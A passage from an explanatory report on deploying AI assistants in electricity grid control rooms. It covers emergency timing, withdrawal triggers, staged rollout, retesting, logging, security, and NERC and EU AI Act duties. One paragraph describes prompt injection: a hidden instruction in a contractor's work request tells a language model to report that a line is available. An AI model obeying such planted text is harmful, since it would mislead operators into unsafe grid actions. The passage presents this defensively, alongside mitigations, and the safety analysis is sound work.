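To give 35 minutes' warning of the two blackouts, an alarm would have had to sound at about 15:31 in Ohio, when one of the three lines had already hit a tree, and at about 11:58 in Spain, before the first power swing. The main evidence in Spain at that time was unsteady voltage, and Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos list voltage fluctuations on four earlier days in 2025, including 22 and 24 April. An alarm sensitive enough to warn by 11:58 might also have sounded on those days, when no blackout followed. Those alarms would have reflected a real weakness in the grid, but operators might have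 learned to expect no blackout after them.

An alarm's content matters as much as its timing. It should include what has happened, which options have failed and how much time is left, as in "Line 1 opened at 18:00. Two switching plans fail the contingency check. No tested option remains. Eleven minutes left." The message "Low confidence" alone leaves the operator to find out what is wrong. The assistant should also list any actions already under way, including those of other operators, so that nobody bases a plan on grid conditions that are about to change.

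### Fifteen minutes, step by step

A 15-minute deadline gives operators less than half of the competition's ideal warning time, but the checks can still fit within it, as an invented example shows. Three identical lines together carry 1,100 MW to a city, and each can carry 500 MW indefinitely or 600 MW for 15 minutes. At 18:00, line 1 disconnects. The other two now carry 550 MW each, so the operators have until 18:15 to reduce their combined flow by at least 100 MW.

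At 17:55, the assistant had recommended cutting the output of the city's power station by 80 MW to relieve a line elsewhere. This was safe with three lines in service, even if one of them failed, but with only two in service it would raise the flow on each from 550 to 590 MW.

| Minute | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Confirm the event | The breakers on line 1 are open, its flow is zero, and the flow on each of the other lines has jumped from 367 to 550 MW |
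| 1–2 | Check the age of the data | The assistant's grid model dates from 17:58, so the operator starts a new state estimate |
| 2–3 | Discard advice for the earlier grid | The operator clears the 17:55 recommendation and tells colleagues not to carry it out |
| 3–5 | Request options | The assistant offers a topology change that moves 120 MW to another route, or 120 MW more from the city's power station |
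| 5–7 | Validate | In study mode, both options leave 490 MW on each line and cause no new overload or voltage problem |
| 7–8 | Have a second person challenge the choice | A colleague checks the work schedule and finds a crew at the substation, which rules out the topology change |
| 8–9 | Execute | The operator phones the power station, and the person there repeats the instruction back |
| 9–15 | Confirm the effect | The power station adds 20 MW a minute. At minute 11 each line should carry 530 MW, and at minute 14 it should carry 500 MW |

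The operators have to work backwards from the deadline. The power station needs five minutes to add the first 100 MW, plus a minute for the call, so they must order the increase by minute 9. If they can disconnect 100 MW of demand in three minutes, they must order that by minute 12. If the check at minute 11 shows that the flows are not falling as predicted, they have one minute to decide on load shedding.

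If the new state estimate has not solved by minute 5, the operator should stop waiting for the assistant. The power station is in the city and the two lines are identical, so every 100 MW it adds takes about 50 MW off each line. The operator can use that figure to begin the increase while someone else looks for the fault in the estimate.

The second person needs information that is not on the assistant's screen. In this case, the topology change passed in study mode because the grid model did not include the crew. It also helps to ask this person a specific question, such as "What would make this plan fail?", instead of asking for a signature.

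The timings in the table are assumptions, and a transmission system operator would have to test them in a simulator. The engineer in the ACAT trial once took more than 15 minutes with the assistant, even without a colleague or coordinator to consult.

Meeting the deadline also doesn't make the grid secure. If another line failed at minute 15, the last remaining line would have to carry 980 MW. To meet PJM's 30-minute rule, the operators would have to return line 1 to service by 18:30 or find another 380 MW of relief, starting again with fresh data.

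### When to withdraw the assistant

Leyli-abadi and colleagues include continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour for anomalies among the eight core functions of their framework. Operators also need to know before an emergency which anomalies mean they should stop using the AI's advice. During the emergency they have no time to debate it, and someone who has relied on an assistant for months may keep using it despite repeated anomalies. The triggers below are a starting point, and each transmission system operator would have to set its own time limits and tolerances.

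| Trigger | Problem | What operators use instead |
|---|---|---|
| No new state estimate within five minutes of an event | The advice describes the earlier grid | Direct measurements and the written procedure |
| Meters contradict the grid model | A switch position or a reading is wrong | A call to the substation, then the procedure |
| The power flow has no solution | The model may be wrong, or voltage may be about to collapse | The voltage-collapse procedure, while an engineer investigates |
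| The grid is outside the tested range | Nobody knows how often the advice is wrong there | Contingency analysis and study mode, with the operator's own options |
| An action has a clearly different effect from the prediction | The rest of the plan rests on the same error | A pause in the plan and a new check of the grid |
| The test signal stops | A missing warning no longer means anything | The unsorted alarm list |
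| The grid changes faster than the assistant updates | Each answer is out of date on arrival | Automatic schemes and actions prepared in advance |

The fifth trigger might apply in the worked example. At minute 11, each line should have lost 20 MW. If one has lost 35 MW and the other 5 MW, the total is right, but the lines are not sharing the power as the model predicts. The operators should find out why before switching anything else.

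Any operator on shift should be able to withdraw the assistant with a single action that clears its recommendations from every screen. Otherwise, one operator may reject a plan while a colleague carries it out. Functions that don't depend on the grid's state, such as retrieving a procedure, can stay available. Restoring the advice should take longer and require a fresh state estimate, a successful test signal and a comparison with the meters. A notice should stay on the screen until someone has done all three, so nobody forgets the assistant is off, as MISO's analyst forgot about the estimator.

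The written procedure can also be wrong for the situation. According to ENTSO-E, the French and Spanish transmission system operators followed a common protocol to counter the power swings in 2025. The protocol worked against the swings but also raised the voltage. Operators who fall back on a procedure therefore still have to watch the quantities it does not cover.

### Events too fast for human review

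Operators also had little time in another 2025 blackout, though more than in the one in Spain. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line and that generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly. A couple of minutes after the line loss, overloads were growing. An overloaded line then disconnected, and part of the grid separated from the rest and collapsed. A plan validated only for the line loss would have been out of date as soon as the generation fell.

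| Event | Time available | What has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | A fraction of a second | Protective relays |
| Spain and Portugal, from the Granada transformer to the loss of synchronism | 22 seconds | Voltage control at power stations and automatic switching of reactors |
| Czech Republic, from the line loss to growing overloads | A couple of minutes | Automatic schemes, or an action that operators have already prepared |
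| Overload within a 15-minute emergency rating | 15 minutes | Operators, with the assistant if its data are fresh |
| Ohio, from the first tree contact to the cascade | About an hour | Operators and the reliability coordinator |

For the fastest contingencies, engineers design and test the automatic scheme beforehand and record who approved it. During a shift, the operator's job is to know whether the scheme is switched on and whether it suits the present danger.

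An automatic scheme designed for one kind of failure may do nothing against another. In Spain and Portugal, automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant to stop a fall in frequency, and the underlying problem was high voltage. EPRI warns that disconnecting customers can even make high voltage worse, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Automatic load shedding also failed to save the separated part of the Czech grid, because the gap between generation and demand was too large.

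Power Magazine reports that the expert panel's remedies for Spain include automatic control of reactors, generators that respond directly to voltage, and emergency schemes that detect fast voltage changes. None of these requires machine learning. For example, a simple controller can connect a reactor when voltage stays above a set value for a few seconds.

An assistant could still help in the hours before such an event by showing how much reserve is left and how quickly that reserve can respond. At 12:32 on 28 April, about 42 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was still unconnected. Operators could have used it for a problem half an hour away, but not for one that would be over in 90 seconds. The panel wants reactive reserves to be visible in real time, and the display should separate those that respond automatically from those that someone has to switch by hand.

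## Putting the assistant into service and assigning responsibility

An assistant that has passed its tests still hasn't been used with live data, under real deadlines or by the people who will depend on it. A cautious transmission system operator therefore introduces it in stages, starting where an error can do the least harm. PJM's experience supports going slowly. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the technology's potential will take time to realise, and describes five needs a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it working.

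The stages below are a proposal, not a legal requirement.

| Stage | What the advice can affect | Evidence needed to move on | Result that sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nothing, because operators don't see it | Sound advice, or a clear refusal to advise, through a winter and a maintenance season and in replays of rare cases | Harmful advice that passed every check, or advice that often arrived too late |
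| Advice for planners | Plans for the next day or later | Plans at least as good as those made without the tool, and planners who catch wrong advice in exercises | A bad plan reaches the control room, or planners stop making their own checks |
| Limited use at the desk | One type of problem in one area, with time to check | Good decisions in service, and simulator sessions in which operators reject wrong advice and find missing warnings | An operator carries out harmful advice or misses a problem that the tool left out |
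| Wider use | More areas, problems and shifts, added one at a time | Separate tests for each addition, and no loss of unaided skill | Any of the results above, or a conflict with a neighbouring control room |

In shadow operation, engineers store each recommendation with the grid snapshot it was based on, then simulate both the recommendation and the operators' actual decision from that snapshot. They have to compare the effects on the grid because two different switching plans can both be good. Comparing state estimators is simpler, since two estimators should give nearly the same answer. De Oliveira and colleagues report that the German transmission system operator 50Hertz benchmarked an open-source estimator against a commercial one and found comparable accuracy.

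An uneventful trial period proves little because it may not include rare conditions. If the days are independent, a 90-day trial has a 40 percent chance of missing a condition that occurs on 1 percent of days, so the assistant must also be tested on replayed and simulated cases. Shadow operation can't show how operators would respond to the advice, so the desk stage needs its own trials.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a similar order, in which owners test first on systems built for testing, then on realistic copies of the working system, and only then in the working system itself. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

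CISA also gives a fictional example of a company that, before buying a maintenance tool, sets targets that include 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. A control room should set its targets in advance too, because a project team that chooses its measures after the trial can pick the ones that happened to improve. The head of operations, not the project team, should approve each new stage, and any operator should be able to ask for a return to an earlier stage without first proving a fault.

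### What must trigger a retest

Test results apply to one version of the assistant on one version of the grid. Some changes to the assistant or the grid require only a few new test cases, while others require repeating the full set of tests.

| Change | What can go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new or removed line | The model has learned flows that no longer occur | The full software tests on the new layout, before the change takes effect |
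| A permanently changed limit | The assistant keeps aiming for the old limit | Cases close to both the old and the new limit |
| A changed procedure | The assistant retrieves or follows the old version | Questions whose correct answers have changed |
| A retrained model | It fails in cases that the old one handled | The full software tests with fresh cases, and an operator trial if the advice looks different |
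| A supplier's silent update | Nobody knows what changed | Suspension until the supplier explains the change, then the tests for a retrained model |

Suppose engineers lower a line's limit from 500 to 450 MW. If the checking program has the new limit, it will reject any action that leaves 470 MW on the line. But an agent trained with the old limit may keep proposing such actions, and the operator, though protected by the rejections, will get no useful advice. Limits that vary with the weather don't require retesting the assistant every hour, provided it receives them as inputs and the original tests covered their range.

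A better average can also hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 1,000 test cases and the retrained one fails in 6. If the old version handled five of those six correctly, operators will meet errors they have not learned to expect. The test report should therefore list the cases that changed from pass to fail.

Silent updates are a particular risk with language models that run on a supplier's computers. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers train a large model and then share it with customers, who adapt it with little effort. This saves utilities work but leaves most of the model under the supplier's control. A utility that runs the model on its own computers can check for updates by comparing the file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, but it can't do this with a hosted model.

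A control room could put the same 50 questions to a hosted model each morning and compare the answers. Suppliers usually build some randomness into the answers, so the comparison should cover the commands and numbers, not the wording. If an update introduced errors in 2 percent of requests, a random set of 50 would have a 36 percent chance of showing none, so the contract has to require notice before any update. CISA also says that suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and that customers should control when AI features are switched on or off.

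Performance can also decline when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Rooftop solar, for example, might spread a little each month until power flows no longer resemble the training data. CISA calls this model drift. No single event triggers a retest in such cases, so the assistant also needs retests on a fixed schedule, such as before each winter and summer, and a preset performance level below which operators return to their conventional tools.

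### What to log

After an incident, investigators need to know what the operator saw as well as what the operator did.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each snapshot | Old, missing or wrong data |
| Versions of the model, its settings, the grid model, the limits and the documents | A change that caused the error |
| Every option in the order shown, and those the filter removed | Whether a better option was available |
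| The result of each check: passed, failed, unsolved or not run | Where bad advice got through |
| What the operator tested, chose and altered, with times | Whether there was time to check, and whether the plan changed afterwards |
| The operator's reason | Facts that the software did not have |
| Predicted and measured results | An error in the grid model or the action |

Suppose the operator in the earlier 15-minute example had followed the assistant's advice and cut the power station's output at 18:03, after line 1 failed. The log might show that the assistant gave this advice at 17:55, when it was sound, and that the screen still displayed it after the failure, which would be a fault in the display. Or it might show that the assistant gave the advice at 18:02 using an old grid model, which would be a fault in the data link. If the log contained only "advice accepted", investigators might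 blame the operator in both cases.

The assistant should also log every run in which it found no problem, because a missed warning otherwise leaves no trace. CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the log, separate from any person or ordinary machine. Clocks also need to be synchronised. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had trouble putting events in order because many recorders' clocks were not. Engineers can test whether a log is complete enough by picking a few entries each month and trying to reproduce the advice from them.

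### Why the acceptance rate is a poor monitor

The acceptance rate is easy to calculate from this log, but it can stay the same while the assistant gets worse. The invented figures below cover 1,000 recommendations each month.

| Month | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones followed | Right ones rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 5 | 10 | 98.5% |
| June | 40 | 35 | 10 | 98.5% |

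Operators followed seven times as many wrong recommendations in June. Acceptance times could also show this. If a study-mode test takes two minutes and operators now typically accept advice within 20 seconds, they are not running the test. Engineers can also recheck a random sample of accepted advice using later, corrected data, and count the problems that contingency analysis found but the assistant missed.

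Engineers can also monitor the gap between predicted and measured flows. Suppose these errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. A single error of 12 MW means little. But the average of 25 independent errors has a standard deviation of only 10/√25 = 2 MW, so an average above 6 MW would be very unlikely by chance. Engineers should then look for a cause, which could be the grid model, a meter or the assistant.

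### Security and separation from the control system

An assistant can give bad advice if someone has tampered with its inputs. State estimation can often detect one false measurement, but it may miss several that agree with each other. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a method that uses signs such as missing data, zeros and noise to sort data streams from phasor measurement units, which are fast sensors with synchronised clocks, into reliable, suspect, bad and unavailable. The method should catch many faults, but a skilled intruder could send readings that look healthy. Operators therefore also need evidence from another source, such as a separate meter or a call to the substation.

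Malicious text in the documents a language model reads can also mislead it. A contractor's work request might contain a hidden instruction to report that a line is available. Because the model receives both the document and the operator's question as text, it may follow that instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The best protection is to limit what the model can do after reading one. In aLLarMa, an alarm assistant that de Oliveira and colleagues describe, the language model can search alarm and network data only through query templates that engineers have checked in advance. This limits the damage, but the model could still choose the wrong template or misreport the result.

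The assistant's account should have only the data and permissions it needs. For example, a tool that finds conflicts between maintenance requests doesn't need permission to approve them. The assistant also shouldn't use an operator's account, because an intruder who took over the assistant would then have the operator's powers.

A control room that uses a model hosted by an outside supplier may lose access to it when communications fail, perhaps during a blackout, when operators want advice. The service may also store sensitive data. CISA warns that network diagrams and equipment lists stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and that even brief measurements can persist in a model trained on them. It suggests asking whether the supplier can run the system on the customer's premises without a constant internet connection.

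CISA prefers designs in which the control system pushes data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. A transmission system operator could send a copy of its measurements through a one-way link to a separate server. The assistant would read the copy and show its advice on its own screen, and the control-room operator would enter any action into the control system by hand. Some one-way links use hardware that physically can't carry data in the other direction.

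Because of this separation, the assistant can't start a test in the control system's study mode. It needs its own simulator, whose grid model may differ from the one in study mode. An operator who re-enters a plan by hand may also select the wrong breaker. Read-only access stops the assistant from opening a breaker itself, but an operator can still open one by following its wrong advice, so the physics checks and the operator's judgement are still necessary.

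CISA is especially cautious about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology because they can invent plausible information. Under that advice, a language model could retrieve the load-shedding procedure in the Logan–Sprigg case but should not decide whether to disconnect customers. CISA also expects people to take part in critical decisions and urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

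### North American rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The standards set duties for companies and largely leave the choice of software to them. NERC uses "Transmission Operator" to mean a company and "System Operator" to mean a person in the control room.

**Authority.** NERC's TOP-001 standard requires the company to keep its part of the grid reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, which excludes discussion of possible options. An assistant's recommendation is therefore not binding until a person issues it as an instruction. Recipients must generally comply unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal, or would breach equipment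 limits. Choi and colleagues explain that reliability coordinators have the final authority over reliability.

**Training.** PER-003 requires certified people in real-time operating positions. PER-005 requires companies to train them systematically and verify that they can perform their assigned reliability tasks. When a company adds or modifies such a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. An assistant may well change how operators handle an overload, and if the company took the full six months, operators could be using the assistant long before anyone had checked that they could do so safely. The company should complete that check before the desk stage.

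TOP-001 also requires a real-time assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. The definition of this assessment lists inputs such as ratings and outages, but it prescribes no method and allows outside services, so it doesn't clearly rule out a surrogate model. TOP-010 requires companies to address the quality of the data and analysis behind the assessment, which would be hard with a surrogate that gives no warning when it is wrong. The safer course is to keep conventional contingency analysis as the official assessment. TOP-010 also requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, which FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003.

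**Cybersecurity.** NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards apply to computers whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead planning tool would probably not qualify. An assistant that advises on 15-minute emergencies might, even with a read-only connection, because misuse of its advice could cause harm within that time. Covered systems are subject to rules on electronic access, software changes and suppliers. A company that plans to move a tool from the planning office to the control-room desk should settle the tool's classification first, since it may need a different network and a different contract.

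NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but its advice is not binding. Choi and colleagues, whose report drew on interviews with industry specialists, including one from NERC, list validating and certifying AI models among the remaining challenges. A company can therefore comply with every reliability standard and still have little evidence that its assistant gives good advice.

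### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text adds that such components directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example.

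Whether a grid assistant is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended use and the effect of a failure. There is a strong case for treating an assistant that warns of voltage collapse or advises on load shedding as a safety component. The case is weaker for a tool that only looks for cheaper redispatch while separate software enforces every limit. A program that only retrieves documents may qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. A conventional search without a trained model, like the first version of GridOptions, may not count as AI under the Act. An operator's final approval does not automatically take a tool out of the high-risk category.

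Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The article mentions systems that give people recommendations for decisions, so it closely fits a high-risk grid assistant.

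The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggested that making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. A supplier could still add a warning to the screen and claim to have dealt with the problem. Trials that give operators wrong advice would be much better evidence that oversight works.

The organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A grid company has good reason to keep these logs longer, because some problems are seasonal.

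These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply. A company buying an assistant before then should ask for the documents and logs that the Act will require, because adding them later may be difficult. EU rules on transmission operation already make each transmission system operator responsible for managing breaches of security limits, whatever software it uses.

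### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

State regulators in the United States are starting to ask utilities what AI they already use. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common AI governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use those reports to decide what future rules are needed (WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026)).

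The New York commission's order opens an inquiry into utilities' use of AI and contains no findings about particular systems, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The commission's concerns include invented information, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may fail when conditions change. The uses reported so far include outage prediction, inspections and customer service, but not advice to transmission operators. A separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the statewide transmission grid, so the utilities' inventories may reveal little about assistants in its control room.

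An inventory can uncover AI that came with a supplier's product without the control room choosing it. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that their petition seeks details of each system's level of human oversight and of outside suppliers. If a person approves every action, a useful answer would also include how long that person has and what they can check.

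### Responsibility for advice that nobody could check

CISA's guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but it does not specify which ones. NERC's standards and the AI Act mostly impose duties on organisations. Inside a control room, though, the person who gave the instruction is the easiest to blame, particularly if the log shows that they clicked "accept".

The case for holding operators responsible is that they have the authority to reject the assistant's advice and may have information it lacks. They might also check the advice less carefully if they expected no consequences. Operators already act on information they can't fully verify, such as a state estimate, and are still considered responsible for the grid.

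But authority to refuse means little without the time to find out whether refusal is wise. Suppose an overload has a deadline of 15 minutes, an action takes three minutes to carry out, and checking it takes five. The latest time at which advice can arrive and still be checked is

15 − 3 − 5 = minute 7

If the assistant first recommends the action at minute 10, the operator has to follow the advice unchecked or do something else. It would be unfair to blame the operator for not running a check that could not have finished in time. The people who decided that the assistant could give advice so late bear more of the responsibility.

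An operator's responsibility for following unchecked advice depends partly on whether they had a tested alternative. If the written procedure offered a safe action that would still have worked, the operator chose to ignore it and can fairly be asked why. If there was no such action, the organisation had left the operator with only bad choices.

Following unchecked advice can sometimes do less harm than the alternative, so a rule that always forbids it would also be too simple. Suppose the prepared alternative is load shedding, which does 10 units of harm every time. The assistant's action does no harm when it is right and 500 units when it is wrong. If the advice is wrong in 1 percent of such emergencies, following it does 5 units of harm on average, half as much as load shedding. If it is wrong in 3 percent, the average is 15 units and load shedding is better.

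An operator can't estimate that error rate with five minutes left. The organisation can try to estimate it beforehand, but showing that it is below 1 percent would again take about 300 independent cases without an error. Few control rooms will have recorded that many comparable emergencies, so most of the cases would have to come from simulation. If managers then decide that operators should follow the advice without checking it, they have in effect approved an automatic control scheme in which a person passes on the commands, and they should test it and take responsibility for it accordingly.

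Otherwise, the assistant should stop recommending an action once too little time is left to check it, and show the prepared alternative instead. The division of responsibility below would suit an assistant that works this way.

| Who | What they should answer for |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Known faults it did not disclose, and changes made without notice |
| Engineers | The grid model, the limits and the tests |
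| Managers | Where operators may use the assistant, how much time and training they get, and the fallback |
| Operator | Using the assistant within those rules, running the checks that time allows, and reporting doubts |
| Reliability coordinator | Its own review of the plan, where there is time for one |

CISA recommends agreeing on such roles before an incident, partly to avoid confusion over liability. After an incident, investigators should judge the operator's decision only by what was on the screen at the time. The same standard has to protect an operator who rejected advice because there was no time to check it, even if the advice later proves right.
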